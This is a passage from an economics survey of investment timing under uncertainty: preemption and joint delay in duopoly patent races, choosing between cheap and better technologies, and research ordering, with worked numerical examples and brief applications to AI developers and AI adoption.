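A firm with no rival would adopt in year 15, when another year's fall in the price no longer makes up for the profit lost by waiting. A follower has only $1.2 million a year to gain, so it waits until year 26.5, and its position is worth $28.3 million today. A leader that adopted in year 15 would have a position worth $35.8 million. Both firms would rather be the leader, so each plans to adopt slightly before the other, and the date of the first adoption gets earlier until leading is also worth only $28.3 million. This happens in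 year 7.2, and at any earlier date a firm would rather let its rival go first.

Fudenberg and Tirole call this outcome rent equalisation. The leader is still the only adopter for 19 years, but it pays $56 million for something that would have cost $30 million in year 15, which cancels the whole advantage of being first.

They also found that the two firms may instead adopt together, at a late date, if preemption offers little gain. In Steg's second set of numbers, each firm earns $0.6 million a year from its old technology until one of them adopts the new one. The other firm then earns nothing until it adopts too, and a sole adopter earns $2.2 million a year instead of $3 million. With preemption, the first firm would now adopt in year 13, and each position would be worth $35.2 million. If both firms wait until year 35, each position is worth $41.9 million. A firm that instead adopted first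 at the best time, year 23, would get $41.0 million, so neither has a reason to do so.

### A patent whose value moves at random

In Weeds's model, two firms compete for a patent. As in Loury's race, a firm pays a single sum, K, to start research, then makes the discovery at a constant hazard rate, h, and only the first to succeed gets anything. The patent's current value, π, follows geometric Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ, and the winner receives the value of π at the moment of discovery. Each firm can see π and knows whether the other has started.

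A firm with no rival has a research project worth hπ/(r + h − μ) once it has started, where r is the interest rate. It would break even if π were (r + h − μ)/h × K. As in McDonald and Siegel's model, it waits for a multiple of that figure:

lone firm's trigger = β₀/(β₀ − 1) × (r + h − μ)/h × K

Here β₀ is the β of the lone investor's problem, with the drift now written μ.

With two firms, the solution starts from the end. Suppose that the leader is already at work and the follower is deciding when to join. Its trigger is

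follower's trigger = β₁/(β₁ − 1) × (r + 2h − μ)/h × K

where β₁ solves the same equation as β₀, but with r + h in place of r.

The leader's research changes both parts of this formula. It lowers the value of the follower's project to hπ/(r + 2h − μ), because the leader may make the discovery first. The follower therefore needs a more valuable patent to break even, which delays its investment. The leader may also succeed while the follower is still waiting, which would make the follower's option worthless. As with McDonald and Siegel's lone firm, the hazard rate for this loss is added to the interest rate, so the follower accepts a smaller margin above break-even, which brings its investment forward.

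Once the follower's trigger is known, so is the leader's payoff:

hπ/(r + h − μ) − K − D × (π/π_F)^β₁

The first two terms are the leader's value if it could always work alone. D is the value it loses when the follower joins, at the trigger π_F. The last factor discounts that loss for the time until the follower joins and for the chance that the leader has already made the discovery by then.

A lone firm can choose the best moment to start, but a leader cannot, because its rival would start just before then. The leader instead starts at the lowest π at which leading is worth as much as following. This trigger has no simple formula but is easy to compute numerically.

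The firms might also wait and start together. The common trigger that suits them best is

joint trigger = β₀/(β₀ − 1) × (r + 2h − μ)/h × K

The multiple in the joint trigger is the same as the lone firm's, because while both firms wait, neither can make the discovery that would end the other's option. The second part is the same as the follower's, because both firms will be working on the discovery once they invest. The joint trigger is therefore higher than both the lone firm's and the follower's.

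### Haste at low volatility, delay at high volatility

Let the interest rate be 4 per cent, the drift zero, the hazard rate 0.2 and the cost of research $1 billion. The table gives the value of the patent, in billions of dollars, at which research starts.

| | Volatility 20% | Volatility 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lone firm would break even | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Lone firm starts | 2.40 | 5.91 |
| Preemption: leader starts | 1.26 | 1.67 |
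| Preemption: follower starts | 2.93 | 4.46 |
| Both wait and start together | 4.40 (not an equilibrium) | 10.83 |
| One owner of both laboratories starts the first | 2.40 | 6.09 |
| One owner of both laboratories starts the second | 17.60 | 26.77 |

At 20 per cent volatility, β₀ is 2 and β₁ is 4. A lone firm waits until the patent is worth twice its break-even value, but preemption leads the first firm to invest when the patent is worth only 5 per cent more than break-even. Each rival's position is then worth $11 million, while a lone firm's option on the same opportunity would be worth $275 million. Rivalry therefore eliminates nearly all of the value of waiting.

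Both firms would gain if both waited until the patent was worth $4.4 billion, but neither could trust the other to wait. A firm that expected its rival to wait would do better by starting as soon as π passed about $1.39 billion. At a π of $2 billion, starting would be worth $427 million and waiting only $207 million.

At 50 per cent volatility, β₀ falls to 1.255 and β₁ to 1.973. The lone firm waits until $5.9 billion, but a follower starts at $4.46 billion. The leader's presence raises the follower's break-even figure from 1.2 to 2.2, but this is outweighed by the fall in the multiple from 4.9 to 2.0. A leader would therefore face a follower before the lone firm's threshold was reached, and it would have given up a very valuable option by investing first.

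As a result, waiting together is worth more than investing first at every value of π. The gap is narrowest when π is about $3 billion, where waiting is worth $783 million and investing first $728 million. Both firms can wait until π reaches $10.8 billion, nearly twice the lone firm's trigger. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until late in the race to avoid setting off a sprint, since once one firm invests, the other will too.

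With the other numbers unchanged, joint delay becomes possible at a volatility of about 42 per cent. Faster research can rule it out again. If the hazard rate is 1, so that a laboratory needs one year on average instead of five, a firm gains by investing before its rival even at 50 per cent volatility. In the limit, where discovery immediately follows investment, the leader follows the NPV rule again.

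The two firms would do better as a pair by staggering their investments than by delaying together. A single owner of both laboratories would open the first at $6.1 billion and keep the second in reserve until $26.8 billion. Compared with this plan, rivals who wait together start too late and then do too much research at once, while rivals who preempt each other start too early. Weeds argues that the single owner's plan would also be best for society if consumers' gain from the invention were always proportional to the value of the patent, a condition that leaves out any harm the invention might do.

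### Would rivals choose to hold back?

The preemptive equilibrium still exists at 50 per cent volatility. When π is between $1.67 billion and $4.46 billion, leading is worth more than following, so a firm that expects its rival to start soon will want to start first. The firms could also settle on any common trigger between about $6.1 billion and $10.8 billion. The theory alone is therefore consistent with research starting at $1.67 billion or at more than six times that figure.

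Weeds chooses the latest date, following Fudenberg and Tirole's argument that if one equilibrium is better for both firms than all the others, it is the most reasonable one to expect. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe it as a natural focal point, an outcome that players can settle on without talking because it stands out. When π is $1.67 billion, waiting together is worth $375 million to each firm, and preemption is worth $148 million. Weeds calls preemption in such a case "somewhat irrational."

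But a firm that holds back takes a risk. Suppose that π has reached $3 billion, that a firm thinks its rival will either start at once or wait until $10.8 billion, and that a coin toss decides who leads if both try to start at once. If the rival waits, the firm gains $55 million by waiting too. If the rival starts, the firm that waited becomes the follower, with a position worth $470 million, and gives up an even chance of the leader's $728 million. The firm should wait only if it is at least about 70 per cent sure that its rival will. Two companies that have dealt with each other for years might be that confident, but nothing in Weeds's model explains why strangers would be.

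*Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that can invest several times in a growing market and compete on price. When demand is volatile enough, or when the market's average growth rate is close to the interest rate, joint adoption is the only equilibrium. This result supports the link between volatility and delay, though the firms are adding capacity, not racing for a patent.

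A different difficulty with preemption is that both firms might accidentally start at the same instant. At 20 per cent volatility, two firms that both started at $1.26 billion would each expect to lose $428 million. Weeds deals with this possibility by using Fudenberg and Tirole's method of describing strategies in continuous time. In *Developing Real Option Game Models*, Azevedo and Paxson (2016) warn that researchers have sometimes applied this method to random prizes without checking that it fits, and that ruling out simultaneous investment is often wrong. Firms that learn of each other's decisions only after a delay could easily invest at the same time.

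### Hidden costs and hidden progress

In the models so far, each firm knows everything about its rival except what it will do next. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* (1999), each firm knows its own cost of investing but not its rival's, and the first to invest takes the whole market. The paper's example is Wal-Mart, which built discount stores in American towns too small to support a second one.

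If both costs were known and equal, preemption would lower both firms' triggers to break-even. When each firm's cost is hidden from the other, a firm cannot tell how far it must lower its trigger to invest first. It also learns about its rival's cost as it waits. Each time the income from the project reaches a new high and the rival still has not invested, the firm can rule out the lowest costs it had still thought possible for the rival.

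For one family of cost distributions (the Pareto distribution, with no upper limit on costs) the answer is simple. A firm invests when the project is worth

(β + γ)/(β + γ − 1) × its own cost

where β has the same meaning as in the lone firm's problem and γ measures how tightly rivals' costs bunch near the lowest possible one. With an interest rate of 2.5 per cent, no drift and 10 per cent volatility, a lone firm would wait until the project was worth 1.56 times its cost. A firm with a rival waits for 1.30 times its cost when γ is 1.5, and for only 1.04 times when γ is 24. In the first case the firm keeps 30 per cent of the value it would have if the two cooperated and let the cheaper one invest at its best moment. In the second it keeps 4 per cent. The more a firm knows about its rival, the more of the option's value preemption destroys.

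In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), two firms are already doing research, and each one's invention improves in random jumps that only it can see. Either can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. A firm does so when its invention is good enough, but the quality it requires falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably achieved little, so waiting for another improvement is not very risky. Later, waiting is riskier because the rival is more likely to be close to patenting.

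If each firm could see the other's progress, both would patent much sooner. A firm with a modest invention would patent it for fear of being second, its rival would foresee this and patent something more modest still, and so on. When progress is secret, firms gradually lower the standard an invention must meet before they patent it. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's conditions, even if these firms used their low long-run standard from the start, they would on average patent later than firms that can see each other's progress. Secrecy therefore slows the disclosure of inventions. Stronger patents can slow it too, because they raise the value of future improvements as well as that of the current version.

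Their firms are deciding when to stop improving an invention and make it public, whereas Weeds's are deciding when to begin. For an AI developer, this is closer to deciding when to release a model than when to build one. Their analysis suggests that a leak about a rival's progress could lead a developer to release a model sooner, even if the leak revealed nothing that helped with the research.

### When a head start lasts

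In Weeds's model, the firm that starts first has an advantage only until the other firm starts, after which both are equally likely to succeed. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, let the leader keep an advantage after the follower starts, and ask how volatility then affects the first investment.

In one example, the leader keeps 75 per cent of its original income after the follower invests, and the follower earns 50 per cent of what the leader earned alone. A lone firm's trigger rises without limit as volatility increases, but the leader's trigger never exceeds four times break-even, which is 1 divided by the difference between 0.75 and 0.50. The limit would be lower if the follower earned less. The prospect of a lasting lead therefore makes the first investment much less sensitive to uncertainty.

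More volatility can even make the leader invest sooner. This can happen because the leader's trigger is the point where leading and following are worth the same, and volatility affects both values. Mason and Weeds show that it can happen when the leader gains from the follower's arrival, as it might if more suppliers attracted more customers to a new kind of product. But the effect is tiny. In their example, raising volatility from zero to about 11 per cent lowers the leader's trigger by less than half of one per cent.

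A lasting advantage for the leader also ruled out joint delay in all the cases that Mason and Weeds tried. The leader had such an advantage if, even after the follower invested, it got more than each firm would get by investing at the same time. When investing at the same time gave each firm more, joint delay became possible once volatility was high enough.

They list patent races among the cases with a lasting advantage, which seems to conflict with Weeds's finding that two firms in a patent race may both hold back. A patent gives a lasting advantage to the firm that makes the discovery, but in Weeds's model a firm that starts research first has an advantage only until its rival joins. Weeds notes that if firms learned from experience, so that their hazard rates rose as they worked, an early start would give a permanent advantage and preemption would be stronger. AI developers probably do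 learn this way, which makes joint delay less likely among them than her main model implies.

### Three or more firms

*Investments under strategic competition and uncertainty* (Mombello, Olsina and Pringles, 2024) reviews 212 articles on option games. The standard game, as Azevedo and Paxson describe it, has two identical firms. Adding a third is difficult because, as Fudenberg and Tirole found, rent equalisation does not hold in general with more than two firms.

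More rivals usually mean less waiting. In Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, each extra rival adds to the chance that somebody else invests first. For the same spread of costs, a firm with one rival would wait until the project was worth 1.30 times its cost, while a firm with ten rivals would wait only until it was worth 1.06 times its cost. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) reaches a similar result for firms that keep adding capacity to an industry. As the number of firms grows, the option to wait loses its value and they invest at close to zero NPV. The model assumes that each firm takes the others' expansion plans as given, which suits an industry of many small producers better than one with three or four large laboratories.

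But firms can invest at zero NPV without investing early. Lambrecht and Perraudin contrast their result with a model by Leahy in which any number of firms can enter a market. Each firm expects no profit, but it still waits for the same price a monopolist would, because further entry will stop the price from rising beyond that point.

Competition for the later places can also change the timing of the first investment. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) studies several firms adopting a technology that gets cheaper. Suppose the price falls as in the earlier example, and a sole adopter earns $1.5 million a year, two adopters $1.2 million each and three only $0.4 million each. The third firm waits until year 40. Because being second is much better than being third, competition for second place brings the second adoption forward to year 17.7. To be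 the sole adopter, a firm would have to adopt even earlier, at a higher price, for an extra $0.3 million a year. No firm finds this worthwhile, so two firms adopt together in year 17.7.

Economists who see firms investing at about the same time often conclude that the firms are learning from one another or benefiting from each other's presence. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that preemption alone can produce the same pattern. Clustered investments are therefore not good evidence of the joint delay that Weeds describes, in which firms hold back because they fear starting a race.

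### When investment cannot be put off

These models assume that profits move in particular ways. Steg allows almost any random pattern, provided that one firm's investment never benefits the other, and asks when delay is impossible.

His test is to imagine that only one firm has the right to go first, knowing that the other will then respond in its own best interest. If that firm would lose by waiting any longer, one of the two must invest now in every equilibrium. With the first set of numbers for Fudenberg and Tirole's game, that firm would adopt in year 15, so the first adoption comes no later than that in any equilibrium, and preemption brings it forward to year 7.2. With the second set, that firm would wait until year 35, which is why joint delay remains an equilibrium.

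Steg's analysis also shows that joint delay is possible only if the first investment damages something that the other firm already has. Suppose that the first investment took nothing from the other firm until that firm invested too. A follower could then invest on the date planned for joint investment and be no worse off than if its rival had waited. Joint delay could therefore never be worth more than following, so whenever leading was better than following, it would also be better than joint delay. The second set of numbers differs from the first in that the first investment wipes out the other firm's profits from the old technology.

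The firms in Weeds's model have no existing profits to lose, but their options to invest are at risk as soon as a rival starts research. Steg's translation of the model misses this because it applies the higher discount rate, r + h, from the beginning, as if someone could make the discovery before anyone had started research. That version would rule out joint delay whenever leading was better than following. But in the example with 50 per cent volatility and a patent worth $3 billion, the two firms can still do better by waiting, even though leading is worth $258 million more than following.

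By the same reasoning, a newcomer is more likely than an established firm to end a joint delay. An established firm may hold back because a rival's response would cost it the profits it has now. A newcomer that loses nothing when another firm goes first has no such reason to wait, and will invest as soon as it would rather lead than follow.

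## One firm choosing between technologies

In the models so far, each firm invests in one kind of project and mainly decides when. But a developer may have several technologies it could bring to market and enough money or staff for only one. Economists call these options mutually exclusive because exercising one eliminates the others. Once the firm invests, it can no longer wait or choose a different technology, so it has to decide on the timing and the technology together.

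### A cheap technology and a better one

Décamps and colleagues give the example of an electricity company that can build a gas plant or a nuclear plant. Demand for the firm's product, z, follows geometric Brownian motion. Adopting the cheap technology is worth a₁z − K₁ and adopting the better one is worth a₂z − K₂, where K is the cost and a is the present value of the income from each unit of demand. The better technology brings in more income per unit of demand but costs more, so a₂ > a₁ and K₂ > K₁.

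Suppose a₁ is 1, K₁ is 1, a₂ is 1.5 and K₂ is 3, with payoffs in billions of dollars. The interest rate is 4 per cent, drift is zero and volatility is 20 per cent, so β is 2, as in the lone investor's example. At a demand of 4, each technology is worth $3 billion.

*Choosing Among Alternative Discrete Investment Projects Under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1993) proposed valuing the option to adopt each technology as if the other did not exist. By the usual trigger formula, a firm with only the cheap technology would adopt it at a demand of 2, and a firm with only the better one would adopt it at 4. While the firm waits, the option on the cheap technology is worth 0.25z² and the option on the better one 0.1875z². Under this rule, the firm should therefore wait until demand reaches 2 and adopt the cheap technology.

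In general, a firm will adopt the cheap technology at some level of demand only if

K₂/K₁ > (a₂/a₁)^(β/(β − 1))

Here the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.5², or 2.25. If the better technology cost $2 billion instead of $3 billion, the condition would fail, and the firm would never adopt the cheaper one, no matter how low demand was.

The condition also fails if volatility rises above about 29 per cent. At 50 per cent, the firm would consider the cheap technology only if the better one cost more than seven times as much. With the original costs, the firm would pass up the cheap technology, even though it is profitable at any demand above 1, and wait until demand reached 9.8 to adopt the better one. Dixit's main result about uncertainty is that more of it makes a firm hold out for a larger project. A large rise in demand is worth more to the owner of the larger project, and the firm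 can still decline to invest if demand falls.

### Waiting to see which is better

Dixit's solution has a mistake in it, which Décamps and colleagues found. According to Dixit, a firm that starts with demand above 2 should immediately adopt whichever technology has the higher NPV. The correct policy has a gap in the middle:

| Demand, z | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Wait |
| 2 to 3.37 | Adopt the cheap technology now |
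| 3.37 to 4.66 | Wait |
| Above 4.66 | Adopt the better technology now |

When demand is exactly 4, the two technologies are equally valuable to the firm. If it waits a month, it can choose the better technology if demand rises and the cheaper one if demand falls. That choice is worth $46 million more on average than committing to either technology today, before subtracting the cost of delay. The delay costs $10 million, which is a month's interest on $3 billion. Waiting only a week would gain $22 million and cost $2 million. As the wait gets shorter, the gain shrinks with the square root of the waiting time, while the cost shrinks in proportion to it, so some delay is always worthwhile when the technologies are equally valuable.

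Value matching and smooth pasting at both ends of the gap determine where the firm should stop waiting. Inside the gap, the option's value has the form A/z + Bz². The A/z term was dropped for the lone investor because it grows without bound as z approaches zero, but it stays here because the firm adopts the cheap technology long before demand gets that low. The four conditions give A ≈ 1.54, B ≈ 0.169 and the two boundaries in the table. At a demand of 4, waiting is worth $3.08 billion, against $3 billion for adopting either technology at once. The wait lasts about eight months on average, and the firm ends up with the better technology 49 per cent of the time.

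In the other 51 per cent of cases, the firm invests because demand has fallen. A standard option model never predicts this, since in that model the firm invests only when the project's value rises to a threshold. The fall in demand only settles which technology to choose, though an outsider might think the firm was investing in response to bad news.

Having a second option also delays the firm. At a demand of 4.3, it would adopt either the cheap technology or the better one at once if that were its only option, but it waits because it has both. Ruling out either technology, for instance because its release would be unacceptable, would end the delay.

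A firm that starts with demand below 2 never reaches the gap, because demand moves continuously in this model and must pass 2 before it can reach 3.37. At 2, the cheap technology is worth $1 billion, while waiting to adopt the better one at 4 is worth only $0.75 billion, so the firm adopts the cheap one. If demand later rises to 10, the firm has a technology worth $9 billion and cannot switch to the other, which would have been worth $12 billion, but its choice was still right given what it knew at the time.

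The gap matters for firms that first face the choice when demand is already high. Dahl and Stokkereit (2019), in *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices*, describe such a firm. Its rival has already adopted a technology that turned out to be only modestly profitable. The firm can adopt the same technology at a reduced cost, or pay the full cost of an untried alternative with a higher expected profit. Because the rival has already moved, the firm faces the same problem as the one above, and at some levels of demand it should wait before choosing either.

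A firm still has a reason to wait when there is a second source of uncertainty. In *To Invest or Not To Invest*, Bobtcheff and Villeneuve (2007) let the price of an input vary as well as the price of the product, and prove that a firm should never invest when both projects would pay the same. They compare the firm to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equal piles of hay, although the firm has a good reason to hesitate.

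### If the firm can upgrade later

Décamps and colleagues also solve the case in which a firm that has adopted the cheap technology can later switch to the better one by paying its full cost. In the example, the firm would switch when demand reached 12. The option to switch makes the cheap technology less of a commitment, so the firm adopts it at any demand from 2 to 4.64, and the gap in which it waits shifts up to the range from 4.64 to 5.49.

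The possibility of upgrading matters more when volatility is high. At 50 per cent volatility, a firm that could never switch would ignore the cheap technology, as shown above, but one that could switch would adopt it when demand reached 4.9. Dixit's conclusion that uncertainty favours large projects therefore depends on the first choice being final. Software companies can usually replace one product with another, so the conclusion applies less well to them than to builders of power stations.

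### Waiting for the next version

The better technology may not exist yet. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who argued that the best time to adopt a technology depends heavily on expectations of future improvements. Such expectations may help explain why shipping was slow to adopt the steam engine.

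The prospect of a better version can make a firm skip a machine that it would otherwise buy. Suppose that the current version costs $10 million and earns $4 million a year. If no successor is expected and the interest rate is 4 per cent, that income is worth $100 million. Now suppose that a much better version will arrive with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, an average wait of two years, and that the firm will buy it whether or not it owns the current one, which it would then scrap. The current version's income until then is worth only 4/(0.04 + 0.5) = $7.4 million, so the firm should skip it. With a hazard rate of 0.25, an average wait of four years, the income would be worth $13.8 million and the firm should buy both versions.

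Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, model a firm facing successive versions of a technology. In the model, the arrival and profitability of new versions are random, and adopting one version makes the firm better at using the next. They find that, depending on the circumstances, the firm's best strategy can be to buy every version, buy an early one and keep it, skip a version and buy its successor, or wait for the successor to arrive and then buy the older version.

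*When is it better to wait for a new version?* adds random changes in the price of the firm's output. When the price is low, buying every version is always best. When it is high, faster innovation strengthens the case for waiting, either to skip the current version or to buy it after its successor appears. Greater price volatility weakens this effect. Uncertainty about when the next version will arrive can lead a firm that buys every version to buy the current one sooner.

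Most of these models treat the arrival of an improvement as independent of the market. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti argue that this is wrong for technologies built for one industry, such as new planes, which aircraft makers develop when airlines are willing to pay for them. In their model, two developers compete to supply the improved technology. The threat of preemption drives them to develop it as soon as demand is high enough for their payoff to cover the cost. The buyer does not know that cost, so it does not know what level of demand will trigger development.

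A buyer should not adopt the existing technology when demand reaches a new high, because the breakthrough might be about to happen. If demand then falls, there will be no breakthrough until demand recovers to its previous high. Once that recovery looks distant enough, the buyer adopts the existing technology. The model therefore predicts that firms will adopt new technologies in booms and existing ones in downturns. It also implies that cheaper development would make the buyer wait through deeper falls in demand, because a breakthrough would be more likely once demand recovered.

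### Adopting AI while it improves

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this reasoning to a company that is thinking of building AI into its operations. The model has two dates. AI's capability is 1 today and will be higher, by an unknown amount, at the second date. In each period, the company's income from AI is that capability multiplied by its own skill at using AI, which starts at 0.8. It has three choices today:

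- It can deploy now, at a cost of 2 that it cannot recover. It earns income at once and its skill rises to 1, but its system captures only a fraction ρ of the later improvement in AI.
- It can run a pilot for 0.12. This earns nothing but raises its skill to 1.2, and the company can deploy at the second date if that looks profitable.
- It can wait, at no cost, and make the same decision later with its skill still at 0.8.

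Tewari calls ρ "modularity". It is high if the company can easily replace one AI model with another, and low if the company has built its procedures around a particular model. The table gives the value of each choice when the size of the improvement has a lognormal distribution and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Expected future capability | Share of improvement captured (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
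|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster expected progress makes all three choices more valuable, but by different amounts. With these numbers, the company should deploy now only if its system would capture at least 66 per cent of the improvement when expected capability is 1.4, 48 per cent when it is 1.8, and 73 per cent when it is 2.4. A moderate improvement strengthens the case for deploying a system that can share in it, but a large one strengthens the case for the pilot even more, because after a pilot the company can adopt the new technology in full with greater skill.

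To be worth paying for, the pilot has to teach something that will still be useful with the next generation of AI. At an expected capability of 1.8, the extra skill is worth 0.223 today, so the company should pay up to that much for the pilot. If it produced only an impressive demonstration, it would be worth nothing and the company would do better to wait.

Tewari also proves that greater uncertainty about future capability, with the average unchanged, can raise the value of waiting and of the pilot but not of deploying. The proof relies on the assumption that a company that deploys today cannot pay the full cost again to start afresh with the new technology. If it could, deploying would include an option too, and uncertainty would make that option more valuable. But the numbers would change little. With an expected capability of 2.4 and 20 per cent of the improvement captured, the value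 of deploying would rise from 0.016 to about 0.045, still far below the pilot's 0.726.

Other assumptions matter more. The model ends after the second date, so a company that deploys late pays the whole cost for a single period of income, which makes waiting look worse than it would for a system that lasted years. The model also assumes that modularity costs nothing, although Tewari acknowledges that in practice it can make a system slower, more expensive and more complex. It represents competition only through a fixed penalty for delay, in an extension. Because the numbers are illustrative and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI, the paper is better evidence that each of the three choices can be right than of how often each is right.

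Companies that supply AI face the same difficulty with hardware. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* that future chips will need very different power and cooling, so Microsoft does not want to build all its data centres to one specification. He prefers to spread construction over time rather than "scale once and then be stuck with it." Building in stages means Microsoft has less capacity at first but can choose a different design for later data centres.

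### Which line of research to try first

A firm can learn about demand by watching the market, but it may have to pay for research to find out whether a technology works. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) asks in what order a firm should explore several lines of research when it will use only the best result.

In his example, two technologies could cut the cost of making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes a year, and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, and its average saving is 77.5 against omega's 48. If the firm could develop only one of them, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7.

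Yet if the firm can develop one technology and then decide about the other, it should start with omega, which is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If it started with alpha and found a saving of 100, it would stop there, because omega would no longer be worth its cost and the delay. So half the time it would never discover whether omega could have saved 240. If it starts with omega and fails, it can still develop alpha.

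Weitzman's rule gives each line a reservation value, meaning the certain payoff that would leave the firm indifferent between accepting it and exploring that line. For a line that costs c and produces an unknown payoff x, the reservation value v solves

v = −c + δ × (expected value of the larger of x and v)

where δ discounts for the time the research takes. This gives 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega. The firm should explore the line with the highest reservation value first, and stop as soon as it has found a payoff larger than the reservation value of every line it has not explored.

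Poor results do not affect the ranking, because the firm will not use them. If alpha's lower saving were 0 instead of 55, alpha on its own would be worth only 30.5, but its reservation value would still be 55.8. Improving a line's best results raises its reservation value, which is why the firm should sometimes try a long shot first. When all the lines aim at the same prize and time does not matter, the firm should start with the line that has the highest chance of success per dollar.

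The rule needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the firm explores one line at a time. In the example, a firm that started omega now and alpha a year later would have both results after two years, and this plan is worth 57.3, more than either sequence. Weitzman also assumes that the result of one line says nothing about the others. If it did, the firm might do better to start with a line that has a lower reservation value, because of what it would learn about the rest. Finally, the rule assumes that the firm earns nothing until it stops searching. If it could earn money from an early result in the meantime, it might begin with a cheap and safe project that it did not expect to use in the end. An AI developer that sells modest products while it works on more ambitious ones is in that position.

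Weitzman shows that a version of the rule also covers work that could end in a breakdown. A firm with one mining machine might have several mines to dig, each with a known amount of gold and a known chance of wrecking the machine once the gold is out. The firm should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of risk. If one mine holds 10 units of gold and has a 10 per cent chance of wrecking the machine, and another holds 3 and has a 1 per cent chance, the firm should dig the smaller mine first, which yields 12.9 on average instead of 12.7. The calculation assumes that the firm keeps the gold it has already dug, which would not be true if the accident also destroyed the firm.

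## Rival firms choosing what to develop and sell

A rival affects which technology a firm chooses as well as when it invests. The rival may try one technology first and reveal how good it is, which makes it attractive for the firm to wait. The rival may also finish first and take the market, which makes it attractive for the firm to choose a technology it can develop quickly, even if a slower one would be better.

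### Copying, waiting or trying something new

Dahl and Stokkereit model two firms that can each invest once, in one of two technologies. Each technology is equally likely to earn a high or a low income, and neither firm knows which until one of them invests. Both firms then see the leader's result, and the follower can copy the leader's technology cheaply or pay in full for the other one. Until the follower invests, the leader also earns a bonus for being alone in the market.

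The numbers for this game come from the example of a lone firm choosing between a cheap technology and a better one. Suppose an untried technology costs $3 billion and copying costs $1 billion. At a demand of z, the income from a successful technology is worth $2z billion and the income from a disappointing one is worth $z billion, so the income from an untried one is worth $1.5z billion on average. As before, the interest rate is 4 per cent, the drift is zero and volatility is 20 per cent.

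If the leader's technology succeeds, the follower copies it as soon as demand reaches 1. It never chooses the other technology, which costs more and has a lower expected income. If the leader's technology disappoints, the follower faces the same decision as the lone firm. It copies when demand is between 2 and 3.37, innovates when demand is above 4.66, and waits when demand is below 2 or between 3.37 and 4.66.

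The leader keeps its bonus only while the follower waits, so leading is most attractive at low demand and in the gap. If the bonus is large enough, the firms try to preempt each other in both ranges. At other levels of demand, each firm would rather go second, so that it can see the leader's result and copy it cheaply if that looks best.

Dahl and Stokkereit assume that the bonus is large enough, but the second range requires a very large one. In this example, preemption at low demand begins when the bonus is about 7 times the income from a disappointing technology, but preemption in the gap begins only at about 40 times that income, because the follower does not stay in the gap for long. With a bonus of 50 times, the firms would preempt each other at a demand between 0.06 and 1.92, and again between 3.70 and 4.28. Firms that started in a tiny market would invest at 0.06 and never reach the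 second range, so that range matters only if the opportunity first appears when the market is already large.

When both firms want to go second, they are in a war of attrition, in which each loses by waiting but hopes the other will invest first. Dahl and Stokkereit prove that the firms cannot both follow the same plan in equilibrium unless they randomise. They describe an equilibrium in which one firm refuses to lead outside the preemption ranges, so the other invests at the time that suits it best. The model does not determine which firm refuses.

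A market can also move between a war of attrition and a race. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, model two coffee shops with the same franchise that would both profit if one of them switched to a different franchise. Each wants its rival to pay for the switch, unless the new franchise becomes so profitable that both want it. Because profits move at random, a war of attrition always has some chance of turning into a race. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, find that attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain.

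### The quicker technology or the better one

The two technologies in Dahl and Stokkereit's model look the same in advance, so the leader has no real choice between them. Nishihara and Ohyama (2008), in *R&D Competition in Alternative Technologies*, give the leader a real choice by adding a second technology to Weeds's patent race. In their main example, the quicker technology takes 3.1 years on average to develop, and the better one takes 6.25 years but earns twice as much. A firm with no rival would always choose the better technology, and would wait to develop it until demand reached 2, twice the technology's break-even level.

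Suppose whichever technology is ready first keeps the whole market, as VHS did when it beat Betamax to become the standard for video recorders. Both firms now choose the quicker technology over the better one. The leader starts work when demand reaches 0.93, and the follower starts when demand reaches 2.15 if the leader has not finished by then.

Rivalry makes the quicker technology more attractive relative to the better one in two ways. If two firms start together and one is developing the quicker technology, the other will win half the time with the same technology but only a third of the time with the better one. The threat of preemption also forces the leader to start when demand is low. At a demand level of 0.93, the better technology would lose money because it breaks even at 1, while the quicker one breaks even at 0.90.

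Preemption alone can change which technology the leader develops. At 80 per cent volatility, the leader waits and develops the better technology if the firms know in advance which of them will lead. If they have to compete for the lead, in one possible equilibrium the leader develops the quicker technology instead. The firms could also wait together until demand reached about 18 and then both develop the better technology, but that requires the same trust as joint delay in Weeds's model.

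If the better technology takes over the market whenever it arrives, as when digital music players replaced the cassette Walkman, the leader develops that technology instead. It starts when demand reaches 1.06, and the follower joins with the same technology at 2.47. A leader that chose the quicker technology would gain little, because its rival could wait until demand reached 2, as it would if it were alone, and then develop the better technology, which would replace the leader's.

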